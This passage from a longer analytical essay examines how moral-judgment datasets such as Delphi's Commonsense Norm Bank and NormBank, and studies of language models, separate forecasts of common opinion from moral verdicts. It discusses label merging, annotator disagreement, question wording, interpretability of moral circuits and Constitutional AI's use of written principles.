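Suppose 20% of Social Chemistry workers would rate telling a crude joke as bad, while the conversion rule for lewd posts always labels it bad. If each source supplies half of the training texts about such jokes, the target is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.6, so the model answers "bad" although only a fifth of the people who judged the act morally would agree. The answer changes from "not bad" to "bad" once the corpus of posts supplies more than 37.5% of these texts. That share depends on how much data each team happened to collect and how often the Delphi team rewrote it.

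Alternatively, Delphi may infer the source dataset from the phrasing of its input. Examples from the Social Bias Inference Corpus all describe saying or posting something, and the ETHICS stories are in the first person. A user who types "saying" instead of "telling" may then get an answer to a different question without knowing it. Jiang and colleagues varied the grammar of their examples ("eating pizza", "ate pizza") to make Delphi less sensitive to phrasing. That probably helps users, but it also removes some of the clues that distinguished the questions.

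Merging the datasets also blurs the neutral class. Only Social Chemistry workers could choose "discretionary", so everyday acts from the other sources are labeled "good". On held-out examples, Delphi got 80.4% of the three-way classes right, and 93.5% when the team counted "good" and "discretionary" as the same. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the unclear boundary between the two classes, and give eating apples as an example. They are probably right about most of the gap, because the sources without a neutral class supply only 17% of the examples in this mode.

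Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi's label for a statement reflects whether "general society" agrees with it. In the training data, however, the label shows only whether a worker wrote the rule or the team's software reversed it. Social Chemistry has 365,000 sets of ratings for 292,000 rules, so at least three-quarters of the rules have just one set. A model can learn about disagreement only if different workers wrote conflicting rules about similar acts. Delphi's 98% accuracy on these statements therefore shows that it can tell workers' rules from reversed ones, which is easier than measuring what society thinks.

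Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8% depends on yet another question, whether a comment is plausible. The figure equals the average of two results from human evaluation, 91.2% for acts and 94.3% for statements. Three evaluators per example judged whether Delphi's comment was plausible, and a comment can be plausible without being what most people would say. The paper's 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples is instead an average of automatic comparisons with the labels, so the two headline figures are not comparable. Delphi would score about 95.8% on the automatic measure, so the mismatch does not exaggerate its lead.

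### NormBank: asking what people expect

NormBank, which is separate from Delphi's Commonsense Norm Bank, avoids moral verdicts. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave workers a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked them to describe circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, spitting is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient who is just checking in. The dataset has 155,000 such norms, with an average of 2.6 conditions each.

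Labels are much easier to interpret when annotators are asked for the circumstances than when they give a verdict on a bare phrase. Ziems and colleagues point out that Delphi classifies yelling and asking people about their sex lives as inappropriate. In NormBank, for example, yelling is acceptable on a roller coaster, and questions about someone's sex life are acceptable at a doctor's routine check-up.

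The word "expected" still has two meanings. Ziems and colleagues define it as "required by duty or anticipated with high probability", and "unexpected" as forbidden, taboo or very improbable. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, keeping to the limit is expected because the law requires it and unexpected because few people do it. Avoiding the words "right" and "wrong" did not separate what is usual from what is required. The word "normal" has the same problem. A designer who wants labels only about what people do should ask how likely a behaviour is, and ask about duty separately.

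Neutral wording didn't produce agreement either. Ziems and colleagues say that a majority can recognise the prevailing expectation for each norm, but independent evaluators marked only 55% of the original annotations as correct. Some of the other annotations may also be right. For example, one evaluator, apparently unfamiliar with Cambodian New Year, marked honouring one's ancestors on that day as unexpected, while another who seemed to know the tradition called it normal.

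Ziems and colleagues also used several datasets without merging their labels, by training a model on NormBank and then on the Scruples pairs. It picked the less ethical act 71.1% of the time, compared with 64.3% for a model trained on the pairs alone. Starting instead with a dataset of questions about people's motives and reactions gave 70.9%, so the norms may have contributed little. Still, training in stages seems safer than pooling because the last stage uses only answers to the question the designer cares about. The earlier data may still influence cases that the last dataset covers poorly, however.

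### Describing judgments and passing them

Jiang and colleagues say that their aim is strictly descriptive. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is impossible for a system like Delphi, because a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be and a model that generates such judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The paper accepts that a good model might give roughly the same spread of answers as a poll of the people behind its training data. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the target, but disagree about whether Delphi is only reporting people's judgments when it outputs "it's wrong" or also making one.

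Talat and colleagues' claim is too strong as a general rule. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that people often speak from a point of view they don't share. Someone who eats meat can tell a vegetarian friend "you shouldn't eat this, there's bacon in it" without believing that anyone ought to avoid bacon. The friend understands the remark because both know whose standard it applies. If everyone who used Delphi knew that its answers came from the standpoint of certain American crowd workers, they could read "it's wrong" in the same way.

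Delphi's first users had little reason to see it as purely descriptive. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the Allen Institute for AI initially billed it as a "moral machine", added a disclaimer within days, and then made visitors tick three boxes before they could ask anything. Talat and colleagues found a similar slip in the first version of the Delphi paper, where three of its authors marked outputs as "approximately correct", including advice about drinking coffee during pregnancy. In a purely descriptive system, an answer is correct if the annotators would have given it, and the researchers can't determine that from their own opinions.

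In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi rests on claims about what people believe, and that they publish the Norm Bank without endorsing particular judgments. This addresses criticism of their intentions, but it leaves unclear how a user should interpret Delphi's answer "it's wrong".

Jiang and colleagues also concede that they used prescriptive standards to evaluate Delphi. One test combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Whenever Delphi disagreed with a sentence, they counted this as an error caused by bias. The error rate was 1.3%, and it fell to 0.2% when the sentences said "should have the right". If the aim were only to describe the annotators' judgments, an output would be an error when the annotators would have answered differently,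 even if their answer was prejudiced. Testing a system for prejudice is sensible, but it requires a moral standard that the annotators' answers don't supply.

To reduce the errors, the team collected about 200,000 more answers, many about gender, race and other identities, and the error rate on the original sentences fell to 0.68%. For these answers, annotators saw Delphi's own judgment and corrected it if they thought it was wrong, a different task from any in the source datasets. People may also leave a doubtful judgment uncorrected when it is already written down.

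Finally, Jiang and colleagues argue that excluding some views is unavoidable because no system can represent every viewpoint at once. That holds for a system that must give one verdict, but here the exclusion follows from how the team chose to present the output. If 70% of annotators condemn an act, the system could report that percentage instead of outputting "it's wrong," which leaves out the other 30%.

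### Whether an average can be an ethic

Talat and colleagues' other main objection is to averaging moral judgments. In a famous contest, the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was almost exactly right, but the ox had a true weight to estimate, and they consider it a category error to treat morality the same way. They add that majorities can be unjust, citing widespread prejudice against Roma people in Europe, and that societies improve their ethics through dissent and debate, which a trained model leaves no room for.

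The majority's judgments can also be inconsistent even when each annotator's are consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three annotators agree that the customer in the change case did wrong only if she noticed the extra money and the clerk had to bear the loss.

| Annotator | Did she notice? | Did the clerk bear the loss? | Was it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
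| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the majority accepts both conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The row accurately describes three people's answers, but it makes no sense as a moral position. A system that takes the majority answer to each question separately may therefore not produce a coherent ethic.

The criticism that Delphi averages moral judgments applies mainly to the model. The Delphi team did little averaging when preparing the data, because most Social Chemistry rules have only one rating and the Norm Bank keeps the source datasets' labels unchanged. Averaging happens during training, when the model learns a probability from similar texts, and again when the model turns that probability into a single answer.

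Jiang and colleagues defend their method with a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's judgments about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. They write that the method may converge on objective moral truths if there are any, and can still give a consistent picture of what people share if there are none. But it can converge on the truth only if people don't share the same mistakes, and the table above shows how the consistency can fail. Rawls also wanted the considered judgments of competent people, which workers paid a small amount to write rules of thumb may not provide. He later argued that general principles of justice must also correct the judgments. Jiang and colleagues accept this and say that Delphi covers only the first half of the work.

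### Delphi's answers to moral questionnaires

Rawls expected to end up with explicit principles. Delphi doesn't state any, so Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to infer its principles by adapting questionnaires that psychologists use on people. They reworded each item several times because small changes in phrasing altered Delphi's answers.

Delphi's answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, then to religious and purity concerns, and least to community. On a questionnaire about five moral foundations, care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty to one's group lowest. On a scale of utilitarian beliefs, its answers agreed with every item about treating everyone's welfare as equally important, but with none that permitted harming someone for the greater good.

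Fraser and colleagues note that this resembles the outlook of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably provided many of the labels. The resemblance is suggestive, but they didn't have questionnaire answers from the annotators. The underlying language model had also absorbed opinions from other text before it was trained on any moral labels. Delphi also agreed with every statement in one part of the foundations questionnaire, so the researchers had to measure how firmly it rejected milder opposites instead, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history".

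They then gave Delphi short stories from psychological research. Its answers were less consistent with the principles they had inferred:

| Stories | Delphi's answers | What the questionnaires suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five | "It's ok" | Wrong, because it harms one person to save others |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley | "It's not ok" | Wrong |
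| Eight other stories about sacrificing one person for the rest | Wrong in all eight | Wrong |
| Five disgusting but harmless acts, such as eating the family dog after a car killed it | Wrong in all five | Not wrong, because nobody suffers |
| Sixteen breaches of convention, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad | Wrong in eleven, discretionary in none | Not tested |

People also distinguish between the two trolley cases, so that inconsistency may accurately reflect the annotators' judgments. The salad judgments are harder to defend. In the original study, 330 people gave the breaches of convention an average rating of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, and a description of people's moral judgments should have reproduced that low rating.

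The merged labels are a likely explanation. A rule of thumb about table manners and one about violence can both produce the class "bad", and training on that class does not teach the model to distinguish them. Talat and colleagues noticed the same thing when Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, an answer that gives advice about health.

### The target and the form of the output

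The dispute over Delphi mixes up two faults that need different fixes, one in what the labels measure and the other in how the system words its predictions. Rewording the predictions doesn't change what the labels measure, because they still come from the same questions, and choosing better questions doesn't stop the system from giving verdicts such as "it's wrong."

| Labels | Output: "It's wrong" | Output: "Most annotators said it was wrong" |
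|---|---|---|
| One pool, one known question | Offers an opinion as a verdict | Accurate, if the prediction is good |
| Merged answers to different questions | Offers a mixture of opinions, features and rules as a verdict | Inaccurate, because many of the people never said whether the act was wrong |

Delphi as released belongs in the bottom left cell. Talat and colleagues mostly criticise its verdicts, while Jiang and colleagues mostly defend the labels as data about people's beliefs, so both arguments can be largely sound without answering each other. Rewording Delphi's output would move it to the bottom right cell, where the output looks modest but is still false.

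Delphi's answers on abortion show why it matters whether a model gives a single verdict or a distribution of judgments. Fraser and colleagues report that an early version of Delphi gave "it's murder" for "aborting a baby", and that a later one gave "it's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew survey, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal. Pew's question was about law, but the responses show a division that neither of Delphi's answers reflects. Reporting the share of people who gave each judgment would show it, provided that the designer had asked a suitable pool of people. Fraser and colleagues mention that the Scruples team predicted the distribution of judgments instead of a single verdict.

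Delphi already computes scores that could be used to tell users what share of annotators would judge something good or bad. In an experiment with a program that writes short stories, Jiang and colleagues had Delphi score five possible next sentences for how likely each was to be good or bad, and kept the one with the best balance of the two. Those scores would need to be checked against actual shares of annotators before anyone presented them to users as percentages.

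The same experiment also shows the limits of rewording, because the scores go straight to another program and nobody reads "it's wrong". Human evaluators found that the chosen stories expressed more care and fairness than stories chosen for cheerfulness. But the developers had adopted their own norm, to prefer whatever the annotators would probably approve of. Talat and colleagues' objection applies in full here, and the developers need to give a reason for the norm. Fraser and colleagues say it isn't obvious what a machine should do when annotators split 70% to 30%. Most participants in the Moral Machine, a large online study of self-driving cars, preferred that the car hit overweight people rather than athletes, but few engineers would program a car to do that.

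Reporting people's opinions can also influence them. Jiang and colleagues note that people are more likely to say one should avoid an action if they believe most others try to avoid it. So even the statement "most annotators said it was wrong" may strengthen the majority's view. Opinion polls have the same effect and are still descriptive, but the designer of a system that answers millions of queries should take the effect seriously.

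### The journal version

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe the system more narrowly. Delphi is now "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants", and the judgments come mainly from educated, white crowd workers. They list four sources for the Norm Bank and leave out Scruples. They also say that starting from people's judgments reduces researchers' need to use their own, but admit that some value-laden choices were inevitable. Converting lewd posts into bad acts is one such choice.

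This version identifies the annotator pool, which answers part of the criticism, but it can't identify a single question, because the datasets asked different ones. The outputs still read "it's bad". On the mixture of manners and morals, Jiang and colleagues now cite research in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. That may justify collecting both kinds of judgment, but it doesn't explain why a model predicting people's judgments would call ketchup on a salad wrong when people hardly did.

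They also compare Delphi with newer general-purpose models. GPT-4, given no examples, matched the crowd workers' labels 79.5% of the time, against 92.8% for Delphi, and they conclude that general training doesn't give a model the full ability to predict human moral judgment. Some of that gap may come from labeling conventions rather than moral judgment, because Delphi had seen over a million examples of how the Norm Bank turns answers into labels and GPT-4 had to guess.

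Later work has mostly turned from building systems like Delphi to testing general-purpose language models, often in the same way Delphi was tested. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of such models, and found that the evaluations mainly test whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

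## Asking a language model for the common view or for a verdict

A classifier trained on ETHICS answers the question its annotators answered, even if its user has a different one in mind. A general-purpose language model takes the question as part of its input, so a user can ask the same model "Would most people say that the customer did something wrong?" and "Was it wrong of the customer to leave with the extra money?" The two answers can differ.

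### The question as part of the input

A language model's training text includes opinion polls, advice columns and moral philosophy, so the model can learn that "Do most people think this is wrong?" and "Is this wrong?" often get different answers.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text, normally with log loss. As with yes/no labels, its best prediction after "Most people think that keeping the extra change is" is the share of writers who would continue with each word. These shares could differ from survey results, because people often write "most people think" when they are about to disagree and seldom report a majority they belong to. Developers then train the model to act as an assistant, using examples and ratings that also affect its answers about right and wrong. A designer can therefore use a prompt to get either a report of opinion or a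 verdict, but still has to check how good the report is and where the verdict comes from.

The prompt also has to specify whose opinion is wanted, as Rodionov and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's results on ETHICS. But naming a role can change the answer even when it shouldn't. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a test in which a language model judged which of two business models was more likely to succeed, from the viewpoint of an investor, the startup's founder or an environmental activist. The founder's and the activist's answers differed by 85 percentage points, although the question was about the market rather than the speaker's preferences.

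Some prompts combine the two kinds of question. One prompt in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) tells the model that it is a Reddit user of a certain age and gender, then asks whether somebody's behaviour is morally acceptable. This is worded as a question about what is right, but a good answer is the one such a user would give.

### Who is likely to be picked and who should be

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond differently when asked for a prediction than when asked for a decision. Its 697 scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each involves two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically favoured group and one who differs in race and often also in gender, class or age. Six models received each scenario in two versions, one about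 who is likely to be picked (or what outcome each person is likely to get) and one about who should be picked.

In one scenario, two equally qualified people compete for one interview slot for a field service technician job. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the White candidate would get the slot, citing documented discrimination, but picked the other candidate when it had to decide itself. GPT-5.5 treated the two as equal both times.

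Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled each response as treating the two people equally or favouring one of them. A human annotator who labelled 720 of the responses without seeing its labels agreed with it on 98.8%. The separation score is the difference between two rates of equal treatment:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{E_{\text{should}}}{N_{\text{should}}} - \frac{E_{\text{likely}}}{N_{\text{likely}}},$$

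where *E* is the number of scenarios in which the model treated both people equally and *N* is the number of scenarios. A model that always predicts unequal outcomes and always decides on equal ones scores +1. A model that gives the same answers to both questions scores 0. For criminal justice, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended equal sentences in every scenario but predicted equal sentences in only 5%, so it scored +0.95.

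The table gives the average score over the six domains. In 255 scenarios, including all those on hiring and housing, the "should" prompt ended with an instruction to select one candidate. The last column gives the scores without that instruction.

| Model | Score with the instruction to pick one | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 |
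| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.5's negative score comes largely from the instruction to select one candidate. It predicted equal treatment in all 150 hiring scenarios but selected one candidate in 44% of them when told to, which gives a score of −0.44 for hiring. Without the instruction, it treated the two people equally under almost every prompt. It may have answered the prediction question as if it were about fairness, or it may have declined to predict discrimination from so little information, and the score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

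A score near zero can also result from many changes in opposite directions. Qwen3-32B predicted unequal treatment but recommended equal treatment in 21% of all scenarios, and did the reverse in 15%. Its answer changed with the question in more than a third of scenarios, but these changes nearly cancel out in the score.

A high score is not evidence of accurate prediction either. Except in scenarios where only one person can be chosen, the prompt asks for each person's most likely outcome. Suppose 30% of White defendants and 40% of Black defendants in otherwise identical cases go to jail. The most likely outcome for both is no jail, so a perfect forecaster would predict equal treatment and lose points. The answer doesn't show the size of the disparity, just as the answer to a yes/no question about the majority view doesn't show the size of the majority. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted different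 outcomes in 98% of the customer-service scenarios, which seems too many for complaints from customers with identical account histories. Bhargava and colleagues had no real outcomes to compare with the predictions.

The benchmark covers how institutions select and treat people, which is a small part of what moral datasets contain. Its "likely" question also differs from the majority question, because only the majority question concerns moral opinion. A model can predict that a landlord will reject a tenant because of her race and also predict that most people would condemn him for it.

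### Which words carry the question

Bhargava and colleagues then tested which words made the models treat the questions differently, using 20 scenarios per domain and a shorter prompt. The decision version told the model that it was the sole decision maker and asked what each person should get. The prediction version asked what each person was most likely to get "in the real world". In separate tests, they removed "should" from the decision version and "likely" from the prediction version, leaving a plain question about what each person gets.

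| Model | Score with the full wording | Without "should" | Without "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.83 | +0.82 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.80 | +0.83 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.51 | +0.48 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.50 | +0.48 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing "should" made almost no difference, probably because the model still had the role of sole decision maker. So the test shows only that models can do without "should" when something else in the prompt marks the question as a decision, not that they ignore the word. Removing "likely" lowered the score of every model that had started above zero, even though the prompt still contained "in the real world". GPT-OSS 120B fell from +0.51 to +0.06 and predicted equal treatment far more often, as if the question were about what each person ought to get.

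Human annotators may misread "Was it wrong?" as "Do people here accept it?". A designer who wants a model to forecast opinion should therefore ask for this in more than one word, for example "Estimate what percentage of adults in the United States would say that this was wrong. Do not give your own judgement."

Bhargava and colleagues also reversed the order of the two candidates and found that all six models tended to pick whichever came first when forced to choose. In the hiring scenarios where Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a choice, it picked the first candidate about 84% of the time when the historically favoured candidate came first and about 95% of the time when the other did. A forced choice presented in only one order could therefore look like a bias for or against the historically favoured candidate.

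### Moral judgment inside the models

The word "morally" can also mislead researchers who look inside a model for the parts that produce moral verdicts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) illustrates the problem with the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The sentence concerns a moral matter, requires an evaluation of somebody's conduct, and contains the word "morally". If a component affects how the model finishes the sentence, any of these could be the reason.

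To separate the three, the team wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens (words or pieces of words), where one phrase describes something better than what the other describes. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed. In 80 pairs the difference was moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 concerned following or breaking norms of prudence, manners, taste or good reasoning, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party. Liga and colleagues call the remaining 40 pairs "descriptive" because they concern how good a thing or situation is, not anyone's conduct. This is another meaning of the word, unrelated to reports of what people believe.

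They gave the phrases to 14 openly available models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned versions of the other half, and had each model continue "[phrase] is morally" and "[phrase] is". They tested each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. They ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced that head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how much the verdict changed. They divided each head's effect by the total for all heads so that phrase pairs with large effects would not distort the comparison.

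In each model, the team had already identified ten heads that strongly affected verdicts on an earlier set of moral pairs. If these heads were specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the effect on new moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares, averaged over the models, was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads therefore account for about as much of the effect when the model evaluates rudeness or carelessness as when it evaluates cruelty. They are more general still, because without the word "morally" they also had the same share on phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to a person.

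The models rely on these heads. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, switching them off removed 37% to 39% of the difference the models made between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while switching off ten heads chosen at random removed 1% to 3%.

The team also examined features, which are patterns in a model's internal state that a separate program learns to pick out. In one small model, 91 features that had seemed to mark moral content had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts. The average fell to 0.007 when the team replaced "morally" at the end of the prompt with "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word became "morally", so these features mostly detect the wording of the question.

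The models can nevertheless tell the kinds of norm apart. After five example sentences, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category, such as moral or etiquette, for 81% to 92% of the prompts. But this information had little effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with it weakened the model's preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2% to 11%. A designer who wants to keep manners out of a set of moral labels should therefore ask the model in a separate question which standard a case falls under, much as human annotators need the option to answer "not a moral matter".

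Liga and colleagues did not include a majority question, so their results don't show whether a model uses the same heads to report public opinion as it does to give its own verdicts. Their models are also much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and they worked with raw text rather than conversations.

### Forecasts and verdicts beside human answers

A full comparison needs four sets of answers to the same cases: people's own verdicts, people's estimates of what others think, the model's verdicts, and the model's estimates of what people think. Comparing the model's estimates with people's verdicts tests how well it knows common opinion. Comparing the model's verdicts with people's shows how far it agrees with them, and disagreement is not necessarily an error.

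*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes close to the model half of this design. It gave six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, short cases in which someone witnesses an assault, burglary or fraud. Each prompt included one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?". The study used 432 prompts for each question, covering four levels of severity and four degrees of closeness between witness and culprit, from strangers to family.

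On average, the models answered that reporting was right more than 90% of the time, but that people report only about half the time. Their answers to "Do you report it?" were close to their verdicts. When the culprit was the witness's best friend and had broken into a house, o3-mini answered that reporting was right because justice outweighs friendship, but that people don't report in such cases because of loyalty. The predictions changed a good deal with the witness's closeness to the culprit and the severity of the offense, while the verdicts changed much less.

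These predictions are about behaviour, so the gap doesn't show whether the models' verdicts differ from what they would expect most people to *say* is right. Many people who would protect a brother still think they ought to report him. The human check on the predictions is also weak, because the annotators judged whether each case *should* be reported, which is closer to the rightness question than to a prediction of behaviour. Four annotators from the research team judged 80 of the cases, and the models' predictions matched their answers fairly well, with an average error of about 23 percentage points.

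*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) has much better human data, but for etiquette rather than morality. In the study, 555 Americans rated from 0 to 9 how appropriate 555 combinations of behaviour and place are, such as crying on a bus. Models estimated the average rating for each combination. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

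The participants, however, gave their own ratings, and nobody asked them to guess the average. With about 40 ratings per combination and a typical standard error of 0.32, individual ratings must have had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If ratings are roughly normal, a participant who knew the average perfectly but gave her own view would still miss it by about 1.6 points on average. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared norm, which is partly true, but a fair comparison would have asked people to predict the average as well.

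Some of the models' errors were large. GPT-4.5 estimated 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72, and 2.73 for reading in church, which people rated 6.43. Perhaps the model interpreted "reading" as reading a novel, while many participants pictured a prayer book. The models tended to make the same errors, so averaging their estimates would not remove them.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which a model predicts a group's average opinion better than human annotators do, even annotators who belong to the group. The advantage comes mainly from the model's low variance, since individual people's guesses about their own group vary widely. Because annotators in Weerasooriya and colleagues' study predicted poorly across party lines, models are a plausible source of answers to questions about what most people think.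 The only way to check those answers is still to survey the people concerned.

Studies of models' own verdicts usually report agreement with people. *Moral Safety in LLMs* had models choose between two actions in the 100 dilemmas that three people had also judged. The models' decisions matched the majority human vote in 62% to 88% of the dilemmas. The three people often split two to one, so a mismatch may mean only that the model chose the minority's action.

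*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how five models and human participants rated the moral character of whistleblowers. Across four conditions (staying silent, or disclosing wrongdoing in one of three ways), the average ratings of models and people correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92 but rated staying silent and going public almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 out of 6. A correlation across only four averages can be high even if the model's ratings don't reflect an important difference. The models also gave people who disclosed wrongdoing much more credit for wanting to help others than people who stayed silent, a distinction the human participants hardly made.

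A model's own verdict may affect its forecast of the common view. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, told models that they had chosen one of two options in an everyday story and asked what share of the public would agree. Each of the four models, in three of the four stories, estimated significantly more support for an option when it was the assigned choice. In a story about a term paper, Claude 3 Opus estimated 60% support for working alone when told it had chosen that, and 40% when told it had chosen group work. Newer models may behave differently, but a designer can avoid the problem by asking for the verdict and the forecast in separate conversations.

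Asking a model for the same verdict many times reveals the spread of opinion less well than asking about the spread directly. Choi and colleagues first had each model play 40 students of different names, genders and nationalities and choose freely. In the story about the term paper, three of the four models chose to work alone all 40 times. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this kind of failure to the training that turns a model into an assistant. A model that can state that 60% of people hold a view may still give that view nearly every time. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) adds that sampled answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal, as people's idea of a "normal" amount does. To get a soft label from a model, a researcher should therefore ask it for the percentage.

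### Written principles and an AI annotator

Part of the difference between a model's forecasts and its verdicts may come from the later stages of training. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compared versions of the open OLMo models that differed in this later training, and found that the gap between "should" and "would" answers depended partly on the version. In these stages, developers can use written principles to decide which answers to reward, and can have another model apply them.

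Anthropic, which develops Claude, described an early version of this method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The model being trained writes two answers to a user's message. A second model receives the conversation, one written principle and the two answers, labelled A and B, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. Its probabilities for A and B become the label. The team trains a third model on these labels to score answers, then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. People still compared answers for helpfulness, while the AI annotator judged harmlessness.

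The second model is an annotator answering a rule question, and the principle is its guideline. Because it is the only annotator, its labels contain no information about how people differ. They depend on the principle and on how the model interprets it.

The Anthropic team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. If *q*ₖ is the *k*-th principle and *M* the model acting as annotator, the target for a pair of answers *x* is

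$$\eta(x) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} P(Y = \text{A} \mid x,\ q_k,\ M).$$

This is an average over different questions, as in the Commonsense Norm Bank, but here the team chose equal weights and published the principles, so critics can object to a particular principle.

Under some principles, the annotator only had to choose the less harmful answer, using its own idea of harm. Annotators given the short definition of hate speech in Röttger and colleagues' experiment similarly had to rely on their own idea of hate speech. Under another principle, the annotator had to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. This wording combines a prediction with an ideal, and because it includes politeness as well as ethics, an answer could be rejected for rudeness even if it was ethical.

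The team got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones when the annotator answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results. A label of 0.6 then means that the annotator preferred answer A and doesn't represent a 60% chance.

An assistant trained in this way may answer "Was it wrong of the customer to leave with the extra money?" partly according to principles that its developer chose, even though the user's prompt doesn't mention them. Publishing the principles helps, but it doesn't prove that the AI annotator applied them as written. Mishra and colleagues found that models often kept to a label's usual meaning even when they were given a different definition, and an annotator could do the same with "harmful". A developer can check by rewriting a principle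 so that some of the annotator's choices should reverse, and counting how many do.
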